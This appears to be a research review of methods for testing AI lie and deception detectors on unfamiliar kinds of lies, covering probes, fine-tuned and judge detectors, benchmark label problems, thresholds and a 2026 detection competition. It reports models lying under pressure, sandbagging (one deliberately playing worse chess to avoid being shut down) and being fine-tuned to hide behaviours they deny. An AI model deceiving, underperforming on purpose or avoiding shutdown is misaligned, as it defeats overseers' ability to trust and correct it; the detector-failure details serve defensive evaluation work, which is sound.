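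These answers were also scripted, so the probes were never applied to a model that was choosing to mislead. Berger tested separately whether models could choose to mislead. Given instructions to deceive without lying and two worked examples, Gemma picked the true but misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama for 67, but Mistral for only 22.

### Twelve settings with half the lie types held out

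If earlier detectors failed because their training lies were scripted, training on a model's own lies should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They built 12 settings in which models lied under pressure, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Some models contradicted facts they had stated correctly in a neutral setting, some agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, and some sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse than they could. For example, one model chose an inferior chess move after being told in the prompt that it would be shut down if its chess rating rose above 1200.

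The detectors in this study were fine-tuned language models from Google's Gemma 3 family rather than probes. Each model read a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?" and answered yes or no. The models were trained on half the lie types, with about 5,000 examples for each split, and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training didn't close the gap between trained and held-out types.

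This is good evidence that using on-policy lies isn't enough for transfer. Combining more lie types in training didn't improve transfer either. A 2024 study found robust transfer after training on more than 40 datasets, but it dealt with the truth of statements, where a general signal may be easier to find.

Transfer varied greatly between lie types. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others, while detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. Training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lying did. This is plausible, but they judged similarity after seeing which pairs transferred, when it is easy to find a resemblance. One of their main examples fits both explanations. A detector trained on models that denied being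 able to draw pictures with text characters also caught the chess sandbagging. Both behaviours involve a claim or show of inability, but both are also sandbagging by the study's definition.

Asking a larger model directly often worked better than fine-tuning a smaller one. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. However, some of the lies were easy to detect from the full transcript because it included the system prompt that had told the model to lie.

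### Rival explanations and noisy labels

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marked the correct option. It then chose a wrong answer with a star and justified it without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about why the model chose the answer, the model is making up a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. Models detected lies better when asked whether *another* AI had lied, which fits this explanation. The result also fits another of their explanations, that a model in the middle of a roleplay avoids breaking character.

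Some of the lies may instead be reflexes. A model that is unsure of an answer may switch to the user's opinion because of the wording, without trying to mislead. The third possibility is that the context changes what the model believes, as may have happened when Gemini was told that it was Qwen. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise a change of context.

The last two explanations imply that many of the labels are wrong. The researchers first labelled examples by simple signs, such as whether an answer changed after the user gave an opinion. But adding an opinion sometimes changes an answer at random, and this rule counted every random change towards the user's view as a lie. When GPT-5 checked the labels with full information about each case, it changed about 25% of them, and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, where a model favours statements presented as its own. The main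 experiments used the corrected labels, but the researchers write that they find even these difficult to trust.

Random mistakes in the corrected labels can't explain the poor transfer, though, unless the labels were much worse for the other types. By the formula given earlier for altered statements, a score of 0.95 on the trained types means that at most about 5% of their labels are wrong in this way, which is far too few to lower a good detector's score to 0.75.

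Systematic labelling mistakes can teach a detector the wrong feature. If every spokesperson who denies a product fault is labelled as lying, the detector can learn to flag spokespeople, score highly on similar examples and fail elsewhere. A high score on the trained types is therefore no evidence that the labels are free of such mistakes.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) includes lies induced by a prompt and lies from models fine-tuned to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that two established families of detector had balanced accuracy near 0.5, the level of guessing, in many of its settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes.

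Some of the labels in that benchmark are doubtful. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous biology correctly when the purpose seems harmless but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly can be labelled as lying. When Cooney and colleagues checked Llama 3.3 70B's transcripts with another model, the second model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. In an earlier version of the setting, Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, so those answers may not have been deceptive.

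Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore built tests with stronger evidence of belief. For prompted lying, they used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They compared four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's chain of thought and its answer.
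- The Apollo probe, based on earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads activations from the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations at the point where the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses the probabilities of the answers.

They trained the last three separately for each model. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

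To study trained lying, they fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, producing 13 models with hidden behaviours that they would deny when asked. These behaviours included fabricating citations in answers about AI safety, doing badly on mathematics questions in English, and assuming that the user was a woman while claiming not to know. The researchers kept only responses whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms. The models with a hidden belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks for one Qwen version and 78% for the other, although the tasks didn't strictly require it.

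The table gives the median scores for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge's balanced accuracy on trained lies was 0.82. However, the researchers had selected lies whose chain of thought revealed the model's belief, which favours a judge that reads it. They acknowledge that the test can't include lies that no method can detect, because proving that a model is lying already requires a way to detect the lie.

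The Did-You-Lie probe kept more of its balanced accuracy than the Apollo probe, but the two had the same AUROC on trained lies. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold no longer separated them. The researchers had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Thresholds had caused problems for this method before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching 96% of lies on one dataset, but the figure fell to 73% when Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using whole responses instead of individual tokens.

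The trained lies also differed in subject from the prompted ones, so fine-tuning may not have caused the whole decline. To check this, the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model with the same secret about the user's gender. The balanced accuracy of the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier was again little better than chance, so they had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The comparison is fairly convincing because it keeps the secret the same, but it covers only one of the three families of hidden behaviour.

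Varied training data gave no reliable improvement in this study either. When the researchers trained the Apollo probe on a wider range of deceptive instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for one of the two Qwen models and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the other.

### Restricting a probe to selected components

A probe may fail on a new kind of lie even when its training data contains everything needed to recognise it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on lies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct told in roleplay and tested it on three other kinds. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under direct questioning, 0.706 when the model reported on its trades and 0.606 for sandbagging.

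They then looked for a better probe using principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They took the top 100 components of the roleplay activations and built up a selection in these steps:

1. Start with no components.
2. For each remaining component, train a probe on the roleplay data using that component and those already selected.
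3. Test each of these probes on labelled examples of the new kind of lie, and keep the component that gives the highest AUROC.
4. Stop when no component adds more than 0.001.

The search selected between 8 and 15 components on average. On examples not used in the search, AUROC rose to 0.929 for the insider-trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging, compared with 0.936 and 0.869 for probes trained directly on those kinds of lie. So the weights learned from roleplay worked nearly as well as directly trained ones, provided that the probe was restricted to the selected components.

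The search needed labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so these scores show what is possible, not what a detector would achieve on a kind of lie with no labelled examples. The components with the most influence on the original roleplay probe transferred no better than the full set of activations. To choose components without labels from the new data, Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the roleplay examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked it to rate how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A probe using the 19 highest-rated components had an AUROC of 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search. On sandbagging, its AUROC was 0.662, which closed only 25% of the gap.

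GPT-5-mini tended to give higher ratings to components that contrasted denial with specific detail. It gave a low rating to one that mainly separated talk of medical leave from talk of projects, yet the search had selected that component for both insider-trading reports and sandbagging. The component may contain a more general signal that is not in its description, or it may have helped on those two datasets by coincidence. The experiment used one language model and only 231 roleplay examples, so it is too limited to show which explanation is correct.

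## How to test a truthfulness detector out of distribution

Yoo and Skapars could improve their probe on sandbagging because labelled examples of sandbagging guided their choice of components. To find out how a detector will cope with an unfamiliar kind of lie, one needs a stricter test, in which nothing about the new lies has influenced the detector. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List everything the detector learned from, and say how the test data should differ from it.
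2. Keep whole datasets and whole kinds of lying out of training.
3. Fix the layer, the threshold and all other settings before looking at any test results.
4. Measure how similar each test set is to the training data, and report this beside the score.
5. Run comparison detectors on the same test examples.
6. Report how many lies and honest answers the fixed threshold flags, as well as the AUROC, and calculate the uncertainty over datasets as well as over examples.

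### What the test data should differ from

A list of what a detector learned from should include details such as the prompt template, not only the labelled statements. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built a detector without any examples of lying. They gave language models questions that the models could answer and questions that nobody could answer, followed each question with the same scripted denial of knowledge, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. But the questions used the template of one of the test datasets, which a list of the questions alone would not have revealed. When they rebuilt the detector without that template, its average transfer AUROC on a Mistral model fell from 0.799 to 0.614.

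Datasets that influenced the design also belong on the list. The same researchers built a role-play detector by taking a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and subtracting its average activations when it plays honest ones. They added some of the characters after an earlier version failed on one dataset. They used no examples from that dataset to build the detector, but they rightly count it as development data, not a blind test.

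A random tenth of a dataset shares its topics, format and authors with the rest, so it makes a poor out-of-distribution test. Holding out a whole dataset removes most of these similarities, but the held-out dataset may still contain the same kind of lie. For example, the earlier transfer from denying drawing skills to deliberately playing bad chess changed the scenario, but both are sandbagging. Changing one thing at a time (the topic, the format, the kind of lie, or how researchers induced it) helps because a drop in the score then has fewer possible causes.

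Researchers also need to choose the similarity measure before they know which detectors transferred. A domain classifier or nearest-neighbour similarity would work, preferably applied to the activations as well as the text. If a good domain classifier can't distinguish the test set from the training data, a detector's score of 0.90 on the test set is close to an in-distribution result.

### Choosing a layer without the test data

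Whether a detector passes a transfer test can depend on which layer is used. On Qwen2.5-72B, the role-play detector had a transfer AUROC of 0.453 at the middle layer, which Al Zami and colleagues had chosen in advance. They tried other layers and found a later one where it reached 0.852, and they labelled this result as chosen after the fact. Without that label, readers would have thought the detector was good, even though it had failed its planned test. Bhatnagar and colleagues used a single layer throughout their transfer tests to avoid this problem.

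A developer with several kinds of lie to train on can choose a layer without using the final test sets. The developer leaves out one kind at a time, trains the detector on the others, and picks the layer with the best average score on the kinds left out.

### Comparisons that help to explain a drop

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the kind of lie it was trained on and 0.75 on a new kind. Training a second detector of the same type on data like the new test set can show how much of the fall comes from poor transfer. If the second detector reaches 0.95 on the same test set, poor transfer explains the whole fall. If it reaches only 0.77, poor transfer explains only 0.02 of the fall, and the rest must have another cause, such as wrong labels.

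The two detectors should have similar amounts of training data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a lie detector that used only the text of the replies improved from an AUROC of 0.698 with 100 training examples to 0.863 with 3,000. A detector trained on 100 target examples could therefore score poorly because it had too little data, and this could be mistaken for evidence that the target is hard.

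Another useful comparison is to ask the model, before fine-tuning, whether the statement is a lie and turn its answer probabilities into a score, as P(True) does. A fine-tuned detector starts with whatever ability the model already had, so its performance on new lies doesn't by itself show how much of the training transferred. The prompt should be written carefully, because a poor one makes the fine-tuned detector look better than it is.

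A text-only classifier shows how much one can tell from the words alone. Training it on the target data reveals surface cues in the test set. If it is instead trained on the original data and tested on the target data, it shows whether the two datasets share those cues, which could explain why a detector transfers successfully. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports a score of 0.863 using the replies alone and 0.904 after adding token probabilities. A probe that scored 0.90 on the same data would be weak evidence that access to activations was needed.

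Surface cues can be very simple. In one dataset from Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Al Zami and colleagues found that just checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, so they also tested detectors on only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest.

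Even when every reply is identical, the questions can help reveal which replies are false. The research organisation EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same denial of knowledge to all of them. Three other language models, used as judges, distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question itself gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so if one can answer a question, another often can too. A text-only comparison should therefore include the question as well as the reply.

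An AUROC of 0.5 isn't always the right baseline for chance. Al Zami and colleagues scored the same examples along 1,000 random directions in the activations. The top 2.5% of those directions scored above 0.733 on the identical replies and above 0.926 on the whole dataset. Presumably denials and other replies differ so much in their activations that many directions separate them by luck. The role-play detector scored 0.721 on the identical replies, which is below 0.733 and so not clearly better than chance.

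When a model has been fine-tuned to lie, researchers can also run the original model on its transcripts and apply the detector to the original model's activations. If the detector works equally well on both models, it is responding to the text rather than to anything that fine-tuning changed inside the model. On one such set of transcripts, the detector built from answerable and unanswerable questions had an AUROC of 0.861 with the fine-tuned model and 0.629 with the original.

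A probe can still be useful when a text-only detector scores well, because the two may fail on different lies. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared a detector that used only the model's output probabilities with one that used its activations. When Gemma 2 9B concealed an answer hesitantly, the output detector had an AUROC of 0.99. When the model gave false answers with high confidence, the output detector's AUROC fell to 0.68, while the activation detector's stayed near 0.95. The test covered only one model and one way of inducing lies, but the results suggest looking separately at examples where the text shows little sign of lying.

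### An AUROC of 0.95, 0.75 or 0.70

Suppose that, on one test set, a detector trained on the target data has an AUROC of 0.95, a detector transferred from other lies has 0.75, and the untrained model has 0.70 when simply asked. One way to summarise the transfer is to calculate how much of the possible improvement over some baseline it keeps:

(transferred − baseline) / (in-domain − baseline).

With guessing as the baseline, this is

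(0.75 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 56%.

With the untrained model as the baseline, it is

(0.75 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

The detector keeps 56% of the advantage over guessing on the new lies, but most of that was available without training a detector. Only 20% of what training can add carried over. The 20% is the better guide to whether the detector learned something general about lying, and the 56% could easily make it look better than it is.

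The lower percentage is also sensitive to the untrained model's score. The percentage would fall to 9% if a better prompt raised that score to 0.73, and rise to 29% if the score were 0.67. Anyone who reports such a percentage should therefore also give the three AUROCs. The in-domain score must also come from the target data. Hopkins and colleagues' 0.95 was for the kinds of lie in the training data, so combining it in this formula with a score on held-out kinds would mix two test sets that may differ in difficulty.

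If the detector trained on the target had reached only 0.77, the same transferred score of 0.75 would keep 93% of the gain over guessing and 71% of the gain over the untrained model. But the target-trained score isn't a strict ceiling. A detector trained on the hazardous questions could score over 0.9 by learning to recognise denials. A transferred detector that didn't use this shortcut would then look worse than it is.

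### A good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC ignores the threshold. The invented scores in the table show how much a tester can miss as a result. The developer has set the threshold at 6.5 using familiar data.

| | Honest answers | Lies | Flagged at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | Three lies, no honest answers |
| New data, every score 4 lower | −3, −2, −1, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Nothing |
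| New data, every score 6 higher | 7, 8, 9, 12 | 11, 13, 14, 15 | Everything |

The AUROC is 0.94 in every row because the lie scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of a lie and an honest answer, but balanced accuracy falls from 0.875 to 0.5. This happens with real detectors too. One of the probes that Al Zami and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.936 on the hazardous questions but flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of responses to ordinary instructions.

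A detector can miss lies even when its scores haven't shifted, because a few honest answers may score higher than the lies. If two of 100 honest answers score higher than every lie and the other 98 score lower than every lie, the AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold that flags at most one honest answer catches no lies. When Al Zami and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on average. Resetting the threshold can correct a shift in the scores, but it can't separate honest answers from lies that have the same scores.

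The threshold should come from a large enough set of honest examples outside the test set. *IdeaLens* (2026), which detects AI-generated ideas in writing, sets a threshold only where the target false-alarm rate implies at least 25 false alarms in the calibration data. A 1% target would require at least 2,500 honest examples. With 2,500, the number of false alarms would vary by about 5 either way, so the true rate would probably be between 0.8% and 1.2% on similar data.

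A threshold that limits false alarms on one kind of data is not guaranteed to do so on another. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which embeds hidden signals in generated text, sets its threshold at the highest of 512 scores from cases with no signal. If a new case with no signal comes from the same process, each of the 513 cases is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has at most a 1/513 chance of exceeding the threshold. The paper limits this guarantee to its own test setting. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which traces text to the model that wrote it, a threshold set on one model's ordinary output flagged about 0.9% of similar text. On one of the models tested, it flagged between 4% and 5% of other innocent text, including text by people. The researchers then calculated a threshold for each of four sources and used the highest. This kept false alarms near 1% on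 all four but caught slightly fewer true cases.

*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written posts about disasters, fixes thresholds on calibration data, applies them unchanged to the test data, and reports the resulting rates separately from the AUROC. This is a sensible way to report results for truthfulness detectors too. If honest answers from the new setting are easy to collect, the result with a threshold reset on those answers is also worth reporting, as long as it is clearly labelled.

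### False alarms on unrelated features

A detector may respond to something that merely accompanies lies. One version of the role-play detector, built only from characters who deny or admit what they know, had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 on the hazardous questions, but it had learned to recognise denials. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. Its balanced accuracy was still high because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials.

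The remedy is to build a set of honest answers for each feature suspected of triggering false alarms, and to report the false-alarm rate for each set separately. The sets might include honest admissions of ignorance, true sentences containing "not", fiction the user asked for, computer code, and accurate accounts of someone else's lie. A detector can have a low average false-alarm rate and still flag nearly every answer in one set.

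One can also reverse the usual correlation between lying and another feature of the text. For example, lies are often less probable than true statements, so a detector may only be flagging improbable text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a quiz in which false answers win points, so a model that has picked up the pattern assigns them a higher probability. In every pair of true and false replies, the false one is more probable, so a detector that flags improbable text would rank the true reply as more likely to be a lie.

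Another option is to hold constant the feature that the probe might be detecting instead of truthfulness. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests a probe only on trials from a single context, in which the model is dealing with a rival. A probe that only recognised the context couldn't do well on this test, because it would add the same amount to every score. That leaves AUROC unchanged, which is also why AUROC can't detect a shifted threshold.

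False alarms matter most when lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that catches 47% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers would flag about 10.5 of every 1,000 answers on average. Only 0.47 of those would be lies, so more than 95% of the flags would be false alarms.

### Uncertainty over datasets

Most studies give a margin of error that comes from resampling the test examples. It shows how much the score might change with other examples from the same datasets. A claim about new kinds of lie also has to allow for the choice of datasets. If there are *K* datasets with *n* examples each, the variance of the average score is roughly

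(τ² + σ²/*n*) / *K*,

where τ is the standard deviation of the detector's true scores from one dataset to another, and σ²/*n* is the sampling variance within a dataset. Adding examples shrinks only the second term. If τ is large, only more datasets will help.

The confidence interval for a detector's average score can be much wider when it accounts for variation between datasets as well as between examples. Al Zami and colleagues tested a combination of their two detectors on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition. The average AUROC was 0.657, and resampling examples gave a 95% interval of 0.633 to 0.680. But scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.189 to 0.885, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Treating the datasets as a random sample of kinds of lying gives an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.86, which includes chance (0.5). Even this interval is probably too narrow, because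 some of the datasets are closely related.

Which detector scores better can also depend on which datasets are included. On five datasets for Llama-3.3-70B, the role-play detector averaged 0.899 and an ordinary probe 0.778. Without the insider-trading dataset, where the probe scored 0.338, the probe would lead slightly, by 0.89 to 0.88. On the eight competition datasets, which involved other language models, the probe led by 0.784 to 0.705. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, also reports that the best type of method varies by scenario. It is therefore worth publishing the score for every dataset and checking whether the conclusion holds when each one is left out.

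Examples within a dataset may not be independent. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the largest training sets had more transcripts than the smaller ones but no new statements. If a test set repeats statements, one should resample statements rather than transcripts.

### The July 2026 competition

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) was a lie-detection competition with a $50,000 prize fund. Nine independent teams produced the datasets, and the final ranking depended on average AUROC over test sets that the competitors never saw. Competitors could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

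EleutherAI led the competition for most of the month. Its two researchers, with help from coding agents, produced about 290 variants of their detector and tested them on 27 datasets. Their final method for competitors with access to activations averaged an AUROC of 0.945 on the validation sets, and another team reached about 0.97 on the last day.

As with any reused test set, picking the best of many variants inflates its score. For a dataset of 400 examples, half of them lies, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.011. With independent errors of that size, the best of 290 equal detectors would on average score about 0.03 above its true value. (The real effect would be smaller, because all the variants meet the same examples, so their errors overlap, and EleutherAI did not submit every variant to the leaderboard.)

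Training a detector on the wrong kind of lie is probably a bigger risk. An untrained judge model scored an AUROC of 0.961 on Iris, which left little room for improvement. EleutherAI suspects that most of the competition's lies contradicted common knowledge, and a judge can detect such lies by checking facts. A team could therefore improve its validation score by building a better fact-checker, which might be useless when a model lies about its own actions.

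EleutherAI recognised that two submissions near the top of the leaderboard could differ by a few thousandths and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception, so its researchers assembled a broader collection of 28 datasets with 6,168 examples. Each of the five linear probes they later ran on it scored significantly below chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The collection is a better guide than two validation sets, but it too becomes development data once a team has used it to choose between detectors.

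The best final entry averaged 0.868 on the eight held-out datasets that Al Zami and colleagues could use, about 0.1 below the best validation score. This difference doesn't measure overtuning, because the two scores may belong to different entries and the held-out lies may be harder. A cleaner test would score one entry on new examples of the validation scenarios and on new scenarios. The first score would show the effect of tuning to particular examples. The gap between the two would show the effect of new kinds of lying, though some of it might arise because the new scenarios are harder.

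Al Zami and colleagues recorded their protocol before they examined any test examples. In the main condition, their combined detector averaged 0.657 and would have placed 16th of 30. In a secondary condition, which kept the model's written reasoning in the transcript, the average rose to 0.758 and the detector would have placed 7th. Because they had chosen the main condition in advance, they reported 16th place as the main result.

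### What a pass licenses

Passing these tests shows that a detector works on particular kinds of lie by particular language models, at a stated threshold and false-alarm rate. Participants quoted in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* recommend training models specifically to evade the detector. They also recommend reporting results as "X-robust", where X is what the detector withstood, instead of as a pass or fail.

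How far a test result generalises depends on how the lies in the test were chosen. Suppose a detector passes on all 12 kinds of lie in a test, and those kinds are a random sample of all the kinds that matter. A detector that fails on 22% of all kinds would still have a 5% chance of passing all 12. With 28 kinds in the test, a detector that fails on 10% would have the same 5% chance of passing them all. Real tests justify less confidence than this, because nobody can draw a random sample of the lies that future models will tell.

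Critics can therefore object that no finite set of tests covers future lies. A more capable model might lie in ways that nobody has thought to test, or learn during training to avoid whatever the detector responds to. The available tests are also biased towards easy cases because, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, they can't include lies that no method can detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* concludes that several ways round the shortage of well-labelled examples are valuable but insufficient alone.

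The objection is right that tests can't show that a detector will catch every lie. But they can rule out detectors that fail on lies we already know about, and most of the detectors tested so far fail on some. If a detector passes on varied, held-out lies, that is a reason to prefer it to one that doesn't and to use it alongside other safeguards. The case for relying on it gets stronger if it keeps passing as people find new kinds of lie, provided they test it on each new kind before training on it. None of this justifies trusting a model only because a detector has found no lies.
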